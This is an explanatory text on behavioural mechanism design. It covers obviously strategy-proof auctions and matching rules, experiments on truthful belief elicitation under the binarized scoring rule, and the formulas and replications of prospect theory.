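| Ascending auction, price at 11 | Quit now: 0 | Stay: 0 |
| Second-price sealed-bid auction | Bid 10: 0 | Bid 12: 10 |

In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 can profit by staying in at a price of 8, and cannot lose money if they quit at 10. Staying in at 11 cannot bring a profit. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, bidding 10 fails the test of obvious dominance because a bid of 12 could win the item for nothing if every rival bids 0, while a bid of 10 might lose. This comparison is unfair because a bid of 10 would also win for nothing against rivals who bid 0, but seeing this takes contingent reasoning.

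Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without knowing how the outcome depends on other people's unseen moves. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction who lacks that knowledge knows only that they will either win and pay no more than their bid, or lose and pay nothing. This is true of a second-price auction, but also of a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium strategy is to bid above one's value. Overbidding in a second-price auction could therefore be a sensible response to a slight misunderstanding of the rules.

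A second theorem in the same paper shows that an operator can carry out a rule using only promises that each participant can check from their own dealings with the operator if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof version. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 10 bids 10 in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a dishonest seller invents a rival bid of 9.99. The bidder pays 9.99, can't detect the fraud, and would have done better to bid less. In an ascending auction the seller can also invent rivals, but doesn't know when the real bidder will quit. Staying until the price reaches 10 remains the bidder's best plan even if every rival is fake.

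The US Federal Communications Commission relied on a protocol of this kind in a spectrum auction that raised $19.8 billion in 2017. In one part of the auction, the Commission bought broadcasting rights back from television stations by making each station a series of falling offers. To decide which stations could stay on air without interfering with each other, its software had to solve a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million constraints. Few owners could have checked the software, but they only had to keep accepting until the offer fell below what staying on air was worth to them.

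The revelation principle does not hold for obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. If a designer replaces an ascending auction with a form on which people report their values, the protocol remains strategy-proof but is no longer obviously strategy-proof.

### Li's experiments

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups played ten second-price sealed-bid auctions and others ten ascending auctions. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid missed the second-highest value by $8.04 on average with sealed bids and by $3.19 in the ascending auctions. In the last five rounds, the errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77. Even the later sealed-bid errors were larger than the winner's expected profit under truthful play, which was only about $4.

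People's better performance in ascending auctions does not seem to come only from having seen such auctions before. Li tested this by having the same groups play ten more auctions with an unfamiliar rule, under which the winner also paid a random surcharge of up to $3. In the first five of these rounds, the average error was $3.99 with sealed bids and $1.83 with the rising price, and the gap persisted to the end.

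Li also tested a protocol without bidding. In a *serial dictatorship*, people take turns in order of priority and each receives their favourite of the remaining prizes. Li offered groups of four people four cash prizes of known value. When each person picked in turn, 7% of games ended differently from what the dominant strategy predicts. When they submitted ranked lists and a computer picked for them, 36% did, even though the dominant strategy was to rank the sums from largest to smallest.

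When Li repeated this game as a single round with prizes twelve times as large, up to $15, the figures were 8% and 40%. A third of those who submitted lists got the order wrong, losing $2.30 on average. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first, as though listing the best one might waste a turn. Rivalry or generosity towards other players is an unlikely explanation, because the prizes added up to the same total whatever anyone did. In the auctions, by contrast, a bid could change the group's total earnings. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds the same ranking of auction formats in language models as in humans.

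Quantal response equilibrium, in which people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, does not explain the auction results. In Li's simulations, standard versions of it predicted larger errors in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones, because a bidder who makes random mistakes could quit by accident each time the price rose.

### The passive clock

In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, the bidder watches the price rise, makes decisions while it rises, and sees rivals drop out. Only the live decisions make the auction obviously strategy-proof. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features by adding three formats to Li's design. In one, the *passive clock*, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a price rise until it had passed all but the highest bid. They could do nothing while it rose, so the rules and incentives were the same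 as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

After the first three rounds, the passive clock alone closed about half the gap in average error between the sealed-bid and ascending auctions. Live decisions closed a further 12% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The rest, almost 40%, came from seeing rivals drop out during live bidding. This information should not matter to bidders who know what the prize is worth to them.

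The passive clock also changed the kind of mistake people made. By the tenth round, overbidding was three times as common as underbidding in the ordinary sealed-bid auction, while underbidding was about twice as common as overbidding with the passive clock.

One explanation is that a clock changes how people see the cost of overbidding. Suppose a bidder values the item at 18 and faces one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Deciding in advance to bid 20 instead of 18 costs 0.1 on average, because the rival's bid rarely falls between 18 and 20. If the bidder is watching a clock that has reached 18 with the rival still in, staying until 20 costs 1 on average. The possible losses are the same in both cases, but the bidder watching the clock already knows that the rival's bid is at least 18, which is the only case in which overbidding loses money. In the study's estimates,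 people in every format with a clock, including the passive one, behaved as if they were deciding step by step whether to go on. In the ordinary sealed-bid auction, they behaved as if they were weighing all possible bids at once.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy, so they don't immediately see one even when it is obvious in theory. People have to discover it from feedback, and how the feedback is presented matters a great deal.

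This conclusion fits auctions that people enter repeatedly better than it fits school admissions. In the first round, before anyone had feedback, live bidders missed their values by about €6 to €10, while sealed bidders in all three formats missed by €12 to €15. Parents who submit one list for one child also choose without feedback. However, live bidding had no advantage even at the start of the unfamiliar surcharge auctions, but by then the subjects had already played ten ordinary auctions. The experiment weakens the claim that obviousness explains most of the success of ascending auctions. It leaves open whether obviousness helps people who play once.

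### Comparing neighbouring choices

Chess suggests that a game can also be hard to play when a player has an obviously dominant strategy. If White has a strategy that always wins from some position, that strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Human players often fail to find such strategies.

Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan (2023) attributed the problem to the assumption that people can foresee their own later moves. Their stronger condition, *strong obvious strategy-proofness*, requires the recommended action to be at least as good in the worst case as any other action in the best case, even if the participant later makes mistakes. White's winning move in chess fails this test, because White may still lose through later mistakes. Picking one's favourite from the remaining prizes passes it, because there are no later moves. An ascending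 auction fails, because someone who stays in at 8 might later forget to quit at 10. They therefore also define intermediate versions in which people look a limited number of steps ahead. As Li explains, one step is enough in an ascending auction. At each price the bidder can think "I'll stay now and quit at the next price", then revise the plan when that price comes.

Zhang argues that all these notions overlook a simpler route to the right answer. Suppose a prize is worth $3.50 to a bidder in a second-price auction that accepts only whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7, with no sale if the highest bids tie. The dominant bid is $4. To compare $4 with $7 directly, the bidder has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. But the results of bidding $4 and $5 differ only when the highest rival bid is $4, in which case the $5 bid wins at a loss of 50 cents. The results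 of bidding $3 and $4 differ only when the highest rival bid is $3, in which case the $4 bid wins at a profit of 50 cents. A bidder who starts anywhere and keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid ends at $4.

Zhang calls a protocol *local improvement solvable* if repeatedly moving to a neighbouring choice that improves on the current one always leads to a dominant strategy, from any starting point. One choice improves on another if it is at least as good whatever the others do and better in at least one case. Whether a protocol qualifies depends on which choices count as neighbours. For ranked lists, Zhang counts two lists as neighbours if they differ by swapping two adjacent entries. If Ana swaps North and South, deferred acceptance can change her assigned school only from one of those two to the other, so she just needs to know which she prefers. Deferred acceptance and the second-price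 auction both qualify, as long as any swap on a list could change the outcome in some case.

The test classifies some games more sensibly than obviousness does. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising your number by 1 always earns you 1 more, so the game is easy. Yet picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it could pay as little as 10, while picking 0 could pay as much as 200. Sudoku with a prize only for a fully correct grid is strongly obviously strategy-proof, because there are no other players and no later moves. But it isn't local improvement solvable, because correcting one of two wrong cells still earns nothing.

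Zhang argues that people miss this easy route in sealed-bid auctions because nothing prompts them to compare neighbouring bids. On a rising clock, each decision is a comparison between quitting at this price and quitting at the next. A passive clock shows bidders the same steps after the fact, which would explain why it helps even though it doesn't change the rules.

The table below gives a selection of the experiments Zhang collected, which keep the outcome rule the same and change only how people take part. Percentages for the list-based protocols are rates of truthful play, except in the comparison from Li's experiment, where they are the share of games that ended as the dominant strategy predicts.

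| Change | Becomes obviously strategy-proof? | Makes neighbours easier to compare? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid to passive clock | No | Yes | Half the gap to the ascending auction closed |
| Passive clock to live clock | Yes | No | A further 12%, not significant |
| Serial dictatorship, list to picking in turn (Li) | Yes | Yes | 64% to 93% |
| Serial dictatorship, list to tentative picks | No | Yes | 72% to 75%, not significant, but people received better objects |
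| Serial dictatorship, tentative picks to final picks | Yes | No | 75% to 98%, objects no better |
| Top trading cycles, list to tentative picks | No | Yes | 35% to 55%, or 56% to 67%, depending on priorities |
| Top trading cycles, tentative to final picks | Yes | No | 67% to 77%, objects no better |
| Rationing, direct report to step-by-step choices | Yes | Yes | More play consistent with the dominant strategy, correct outcome no more frequent |

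The tentative picks come from experiments by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov, in which people choose one object from a menu and choose again from a smaller menu if they lose it. *Top trading cycles* is a rule for exchanging objects. In its simplest form, everyone points to the owner of the object they want most, everyone in a closed loop gets the object they wanted, and the rest repeat the process.

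Bó and Hakimov's results are a reason not to use truthful play as the only measure of success. Moving from tentative to final picks in a serial dictatorship raised truthful play by 23 percentage points, but people did not receive objects they liked better. Most of the mistakes this prevented were harmless, like Ana's decision to leave a school she couldn't get into off her list. A designer who cares about who gets what would have gained almost nothing from the change, although participants may have found the choice less stressful.

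Alexander Brown, Daniel Stephenson and Rodrigo Velez tested ways of rationing a fixed amount among people who each want a particular share. In the obviously strategy-proof procedure, participants repeatedly decided whether to stop or let their share move by one more unit. Their individual decisions were better than when everyone simply stated the amount they wanted, but the group reached the correct division no more often. The researchers attribute this to mistakes that accumulate over the many steps. Someone who gets each of ten decisions right 95% of the time gets through all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

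Zhang's account does not explain why sealed bidders overbid more than they underbid, or why seeing rivals drop out helps so much. Because the passive clock also gives people feedback on their own bids, experiments with it can't show whether they learn from that feedback or from comparing neighbouring prices. Another result weakly supports the account. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas told sealed bidders that the rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at it. This explanation makes truthfulness easy to verify but does not lead anyone to compare two bids, and it did not make bidding more truthful. The same kind of explanation did help in a voting protocol.

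### Rules with no obvious version

Some useful rules cannot be made obviously strategy-proof, however a designer presents them. Li proved this for top trading cycles with three or more people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal own objects A, B and C, and Ana prefers B to C and C to her own. Someone has to make the first real choice, so suppose Ana does. If she truthfully names B as her first choice, Ben and Cal may want each other's objects and trade, leaving her with A. If she falsely names C, Cal may want A, and she gets C. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant. The same argument works for whoever goes first.

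Deferred acceptance has the same limitation. Zhang reports that Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed no protocol that always produces a stable match is obviously strategy-proof when schools' priorities are unrestricted. School systems that want to guarantee stability under such priorities therefore can't also have the obvious strategy-proofness of an ascending auction.

The loss from requiring obvious strategy-proofness is easiest to measure in auctions of several items. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that for a single item, the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof and achieves the best possible result. For several items, Ron and Schoepflin (2025) report in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that without randomisation, no obviously strategy-proof auction can guarantee a better result than selling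 all the items as one bundle in an ascending auction. Suppose five bidders each want a different one of five items and value it at 10. The best allocation is worth 50, but selling the bundle to one bidder is worth only 10.

Randomisation helps. Ron and Schoepflin describe randomised protocols that learn about prices from some bidders and then sell to the others. These protocols guarantee on average at least a quarter of the best possible value when a bidder's values for different items add up, and about 37% when each bidder wants only one item. Ron and Schoepflin also prove that no randomised protocol of this kind can guarantee more than 87.5%. Ordinary strategy-proof auctions achieve 100% in both settings if everyone bids truthfully.

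A guarantee of 100% that depends on people finding a strategy they often miss may be worth less than a smaller guarantee that doesn't. Li also cites results showing that the loss from requiring obvious strategy-proofness is smaller when the designer knows more. If bidders' values are independent and the items are substitutes for one another, an obviously strategy-proof protocol can always achieve at least half the best expected value. But Li considers the requirement too demanding when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the rules. Telecommunications companies that employ game theorists may not need it, while families applying to schools might.

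For school admissions, Bó and Hakimov tested a mechanism in which students apply to one college at a time and learn the result before choosing the next. In their 2020 experiment, more students applied to their favourite remaining college at each step than ranked colleges truthfully when submitting a list, and the final match was stable significantly more often. But applying to the favourite remaining college is only an equilibrium strategy, whereas truthful ranking is dominant in the list version. The designer gives up some of the theoretical guarantee to get more people to follow the recommended strategy.

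## Incentives for truthful reports that reduce truthfulness

Some protocols exist only to collect honest answers. An employer may pay staff to estimate the chance that a project finishes on time, and economists routinely pay people in experiments to state how likely they think an event is. The designer can observe whether the event happened but not what people believed, so the payment has to make honesty the best choice. In experiments with one of the most carefully designed payment rules, people who saw the exact incentives reported less truthfully than people who didn't.

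### How the binarized scoring rule works

An older method, the *quadratic scoring rule*, dates from 1950 and pays money directly. Someone who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. People who care only about their average payment do best by reporting honestly. Risk-averse people do better by reporting a probability closer to 0.5, because that narrows the gap between the two payments. For example, someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance, and whose utility is the square root of the money received, should report about 0.35.

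The *binarized scoring rule*, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, keeps these formulas but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For someone whose true belief is p, the overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. Reporting honestly is therefore best for anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize. Risk aversion no longer matters, because a participant can only win the prize or not win it.

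The results for someone with a belief of 0.3 are as follows.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 99% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The penalty for a false report is small because it is the square of the error. With an $8 prize, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.3 costs 32 cents on average, and reporting 0.4 costs 8 cents. People who choose imperfectly may not notice such small losses. Changing the formula would not solve this, because any other rule that rewards honest reports and pays in chances of a single prize penalises small misreports less at some beliefs, as *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of teaching slides by the economist Paul J. Healy, shows.

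To see that honesty is best, participants also have to combine their belief with the two winning chances to get the last column of the table. To someone who looks only at the middle columns, raising the report from 0.3 to 0.4 looks like a good trade because it adds 13 points in one case and takes away 7 in the other.

### The Pittsburgh experiments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked either a red urn or a blue one, and the experimenters told participants that the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants then had to state the chance of red. An honest participant would repeat the number, so the experimenters could tell whether each report was honest. Each person did this in ten rounds for a prize of $8, and the experimenters told everyone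 that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning.

The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned. One group saw the two winning chances for every report they considered and, after each round, the chance they had earned. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third read a description, without numbers, of how the prize would be decided. The last group learned nothing more about the payment.

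| Group | False reports, all rounds | Chance of red was 50% | Chance was not 50% | Chance was not 50%, report moved towards 50% | Chance was not 50%, report moved towards the nearer of 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 42% | 25% | 53% | 28% | 17% |
| Full numbers and calculator | 33% | 22% | 40% | 17% | 16% |
| Description without numbers | 25% | 20% | 28% | 11% | 13% |
| No information | 22% | 24% | 20% | 6% | 11% |

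When the chance of red was not 50%, the people who saw the full numbers gave a false report more than half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the people who saw none. The average false report was 17 points off, so these were rarely slips of the slider. Only 15% of the fully informed group repeated the right number in all ten rounds, compared with half of the uninformed group. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. Within the fully informed group, the evidence that errors leaned towards the centre is borderline (p = 0.058). The comparison between groups gives much stronger evidence, as 28% of the fully informed group's reports moved towards the centre, compared with 6% of the uninformed group's.

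Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the fully informed group's false reports on uneven chances would have happened without the numbers. They attribute another 25% to people failing to combine the two chances, since the calculator prevented about that many. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, which comments in a questionnaire may help explain. One participant noticed that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked, and mostly gave that answer. If this person understood that doing so lowered their overall chance of winning, the choice reflects a preference for certainty about the odds, which expected utility does not allow. Another participant mistakenly thought 75% was the best chance available.

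Another group was given no numbers at the start but saw, after each round, the winning chance that their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. When the chance was not 50%, false reports towards the centre rose from 3% to 9%, while those towards the nearer extreme rose from 15% to 28%. These figures fit poorly with Danz and colleagues' view that the overall rise is more evidence of the same bias towards the centre. One possible reason for the larger rise towards the extreme is that the feedback covered only the urn the computer had picked. That was usually the likelier urn, and for that urn a more extreme report always earns a higher winning chance.

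The experimenters also removed the reporting task. They offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of winning chances, like those in the middle columns of the first table, and told them the probability that each chance would count. When the less likely chance had a 20% probability of counting, 51% of people chose a pair that was too even and 20% chose one that was too uneven. When the probability was 30%, 38% chose a pair that was too even and 19% chose one that was too uneven. At most 30% of people in the first case and 43% in the second therefore chose the pair that gave the best overall chance of the prize. Choosing the neighbouring pair lowered that chance by only one percentage point, so many of these errors may have made little difference to people's chances of winning. But the rule depends on people noticing such small differences, because the neighbouring pair corresponds to a different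 belief.

### What the distortion did to a study

Small errors in reports can still mislead the people who use them. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. In their version, 142 students did sums, chose between a fixed rate per sum and a tournament, and stated how likely they were to have ranked first in their group. Only some of the students saw the numbers behind the binarized rule.

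Among students who did not see the numbers, men put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. Controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 26 points to 15. Among students who saw the numbers, the confidence gap was only 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and controlling for confidence changed the gap in choosing the tournament from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second group's data would have concluded that confidence explains none of the gender gap in competing.

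This result also extends the finding to beliefs that people formed themselves, in a different group of students. There is less independent evidence. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their check makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would respond the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with questions about the UK National Lottery and planned for 140 participants, but got 8.

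### Testing a new protocol

*Behavioural incentive compatibility* is the property that real people, when shown the incentives, do what the theory says the incentives induce. Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for it. Information about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people should choose the theoretically best option when offered the bare incentives. (The term has a looser use too. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, applies it to research which assumes that people pursue incentives subject to imperfections that the researcher has modelled.)

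Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, divide tests into indirect tests, which look at behaviour within the protocol, and direct tests, which look at how people respond to its incentives. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally incentive-compatible.

Suppose a firm has devised a new rule for paying project managers to report the chance of finishing on time. It could test the rule indirectly by showing volunteers a bag in which 3 of 10 balls are red and paying them under the rule to state the chance of drawing red. A random half would see the full table of payments, and the other half would be told only that honesty pays best. If fewer people answer 30% in the half that saw the table, the rule fails. Detecting a difference as large as the one in Pittsburgh, 42% against 22%, would take about 80 people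 in each half, with one answer each. The firm should also use bags with more extreme mixtures, because the Pittsburgh groups hardly differed when the true chance was 50%.

For a direct test, the firm would show people the payments attached to each possible report, without the reports themselves, and ask which payments they want if the event has a 30% chance. It would then repeat the question with other chances, since the theory predicts a different best choice for each. If most people don't make the predicted choices, clearer instructions about how to report are unlikely to be enough, and the firm should change the payments. If people make the predicted choices but still misreport, the explanation or the screen is probably at fault.

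People may report honestly even under a rule that rewards lying, so a designer can't judge a rule by its rate of honest reports alone. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel tried a rule that rewards exaggeration. A report r wins with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance is 60% wins 52% of the time by reporting 60% and 60% of the time by reporting 100%. Even so, 90% of the individuals who faced a 60% chance reported 60%. They may have failed to do the calculation, or they may dislike lying.

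### The rule or its explanation

Healy and Kagel doubt that the binarized rule itself is to blame. In their experiment, people who saw its numbers gave the right answer 97% of the time for a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, compared with 92% for those who saw none. For a fair coin, the figures were 85% and 94%. They also had people answer in pairs and read the pairs' chat messages. Under the binarized rule, only 8 of 61 pairs departed from a belief they had stated. According to an abstract of the study on a University of Queensland seminar page, most errors came from mistakes and from people not forming a precise belief.

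Participants in this experiment typed their answers instead of using a slider as in Pittsburgh, and saw different illustrations and a different calculator. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version with about 100 people per group, and concluded that the results depend on the interface. Their conclusion is plausible, but their easy probability questions had true answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little or no room for a pull towards 50%. The slider also cannot explain why most people in Pittsburgh did not choose the best pair of winning chances when there was nothing to report.

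Healy's alternative is a *multiple price list*. Each of 100 rows offers a choice between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The report is the row at which the participant switches from the event to the stated probability, and the computer picks one row at random to count. Someone with a belief of 0.3 who reports 0.5 bets on the event in rows 31 to 50, where the stated probability gives a better chance of winning. A participant can see this just by comparing the two options within a single row.

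The price list requires less calculation, but it halves the penalty for misreporting. Reporting 0.5 with a belief of 0.3 lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points instead of 4. Healy and Kagel found that the two methods performed about equally well. They recommend using the price list, explaining its details in the instructions but not on the answer screen, and telling participants that truthful reports maximise expected earnings.

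This advice resembles what the description group in Pittsburgh received, and that group did about as well as the people who knew nothing about the payment. Danz and colleagues accept that withholding the numbers gives better data, but they are uneasy about relying on incentives that work best when nobody understands them. The benefit of withholding may not last, either, because false reports in the group that received feedback reached the level of the fully informed group within four rounds. A protocol that people use repeatedly, or whose rules are public, can't depend on participants being ignorant of its incentives.

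Danz and colleagues suggest asking cruder questions instead. If participants bet on whether the event will happen, someone who puts its probability at 0.3 expects a 70% chance of winning by betting against it and a 30% chance by betting on it, so a false answer lowers their chance of winning by 40 percentage points. The designer learns only that the person thinks the event is less likely than not, but that is enough for many decisions.

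### Unpaid questions

If complicated payments confuse people, a designer might do as well to pay a flat fee and just ask. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared unpaid questions with the binarized rule and with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a relative of the price list. Both payment methods took people more time and effort than unpaid questions. Neither clearly improved accuracy, and the binarized rule produced larger errors than unpaid questions. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the 190 Research Blog from the research network that issued the paper, people who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule.

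Earlier laboratory studies often favoured payment, and Healy and Kagel associate unpaid questions with noisier answers and more default replies such as 50%. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed Hossain and Okui's finding that the binarized payment rule does better than the quadratic one. This is compatible with the binarized rule doing worse than a plain question.

People in the online comparison had no reason to lie, but a project manager who wants to look competent does. Suppose the manager believes the chance of finishing on time is 30%, and every 10 points added to the reported chance is worth $1 to them in reputation. With no payment, a risk-neutral manager does best by reporting 100%. Under the binarized rule, the best report is 92.5% with an $8 prize and about 36% with an $80 prize.

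## Prospect theory: how people weigh gains, losses and chances

Unlike the binarized scoring rule, most protocols pay and charge in money, so the best action depends on how people value risky gains and losses. *Prospect theory*, the main alternative to expected utility for describing how they do this, was developed to explain choices that no utility function can explain.

### A pair of choices

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and 3,000 for sure, about a family's monthly income at the time. 80% of them chose the sure 3,000. The same people also chose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and 65% chose the 4,000. So at least 45% made both popular choices.

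If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who takes the certain 3,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Someone who takes the 20% chance must have 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). No utility function satisfies both conditions. Economists call this pattern of choices the *common ratio effect*, because the 20% and 25% chances are a quarter of the original 80% and 100%. Under expected utility, cutting both chances by the same factor can't change which option someone prefers.

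Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people don't weigh chances in proportion to their size. A drop in the chance of winning from 100% to 80% bothers people more than a drop from 25% to 20%, although both reduce the chance by a fifth.

They also found that people judge outcomes as changes rather than as final amounts. They told 70 people to imagine having just received 1,000 pounds, then offered them either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Of this group, 84% chose the certain 500. They told 68 others to imagine having received 2,000, then offered them either a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000. Of this group, 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. They chose differently because each group treated the imaginary gift as already theirs and so included it in their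 *reference point*, the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses.

### The 1992 formulas

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most researchers now use. If x is a gain or loss measured from the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β describe how quickly the effect of each extra dollar shrinks as a gain or loss grows. The number λ measures *loss aversion*, the extra weight that people give to a loss compared with an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman obtained median estimates of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ from the choices of 25 graduate students. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, a little less than twice the value of a $100 gain.

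The theory multiplies each value by a decision weight instead of a probability. For a single prize with probability p, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.994, so the sum in the denominator is 1.054. Raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.090, and 0.060 divided by 1.090 is about 0.055. In this example of *probability weighting*, a person with γ = 0.61 treats a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5% and a 99% chance as if it were 91%.

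The formulas account for both choices. If 3,000 pounds is worth 1, they make 4,000 pounds worth 1.29. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29, or about 0.78, which is less than a certain 3,000. A 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, so a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29, or about 0.34. That is more than a 25% chance of 3,000, which is worth 0.29.

When a prospect has several prizes, the weight of each gain is w(chance of doing at least that well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better). If a lottery offers a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $50, the $100 prize gets a weight of w(0.1) = 0.19. The $50 prize gets only w(0.2) − w(0.1) = 0.07, although it is just as likely. For losses, the rule instead uses the chances of doing at least that badly and of doing strictly worse.

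Tversky and Kahneman adopted this cumulative rule because weighting each chance separately leads to absurd results. Ten prizes between $91 and $100, each with a 10% chance, would have a total weight of 1.86, so people would value the lottery above a guaranteed $100.

### The fourfold pattern

Suppose someone has a chance p of gaining x and otherwise gets nothing. A guaranteed gain c is as attractive as this gamble when c^0.88 = w(p) × x^0.88, so c = x × w(p)^(1/0.88). The person prefers the gamble to receiving its average value for sure when c > p × x, which means w(p) > p^0.88. With the 1992 estimates, this holds for chances below about 24%.

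For losses, λ multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels out, and the same calculation with the loss weights gives a threshold just under 25%. A large weight on a loss makes the person more afraid of it, so they would give up more than the average loss to avoid a small risk. They would rather gamble, however, than accept a large, near-certain loss.

The table compares the formula with the median amounts in the 1992 experiment.

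| Prospect | Average result | Equally good certain amount, by formula | Median in the experiment | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | Seeking |
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | Averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | Seeking |

Tversky and Kahneman named this the *fourfold pattern*. The formula fits three rows closely but understates how much people like a small chance of a large gain. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested in 1979 that overweighting small chances helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

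Loss aversion affects choices only when a gamble mixes gains and losses. Under the 1992 estimates, a person would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid at least $274. That is more than 2.25 times the loss because the formula gives an even chance of a gain slightly less weight than an even chance of a loss, and because each extra dollar gained adds less value than the one before.

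### Replications and the size of loss aversion

The 1979 questions involved imaginary money and fairly small groups. Many later experiments supported the theory, but some psychologists found this unconvincing, as IPS News describes in *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020). Small experiments give erratic results and journals prefer to publish the positive ones, so a long list of loosely similar studies can make a theory look better supported than it is. *Direct replications*, which repeat the original questions, are a stricter test. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies. The results held for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker than in the original.

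Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss can change what people choose. In a well-known example, most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying. The two options are not described equally fully, because "200 will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the gamble lists every outcome. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to this mismatch. Michael DeKay's 2026 replication with 1,697 people found that the effect persists even when both options are fully described.

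Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An average person therefore needs a gain nearly twice as large as a possible loss to offset it, rather than the 2.25 times estimated in 1992. Few features of the studies' designs were strongly related to the size of the estimates.

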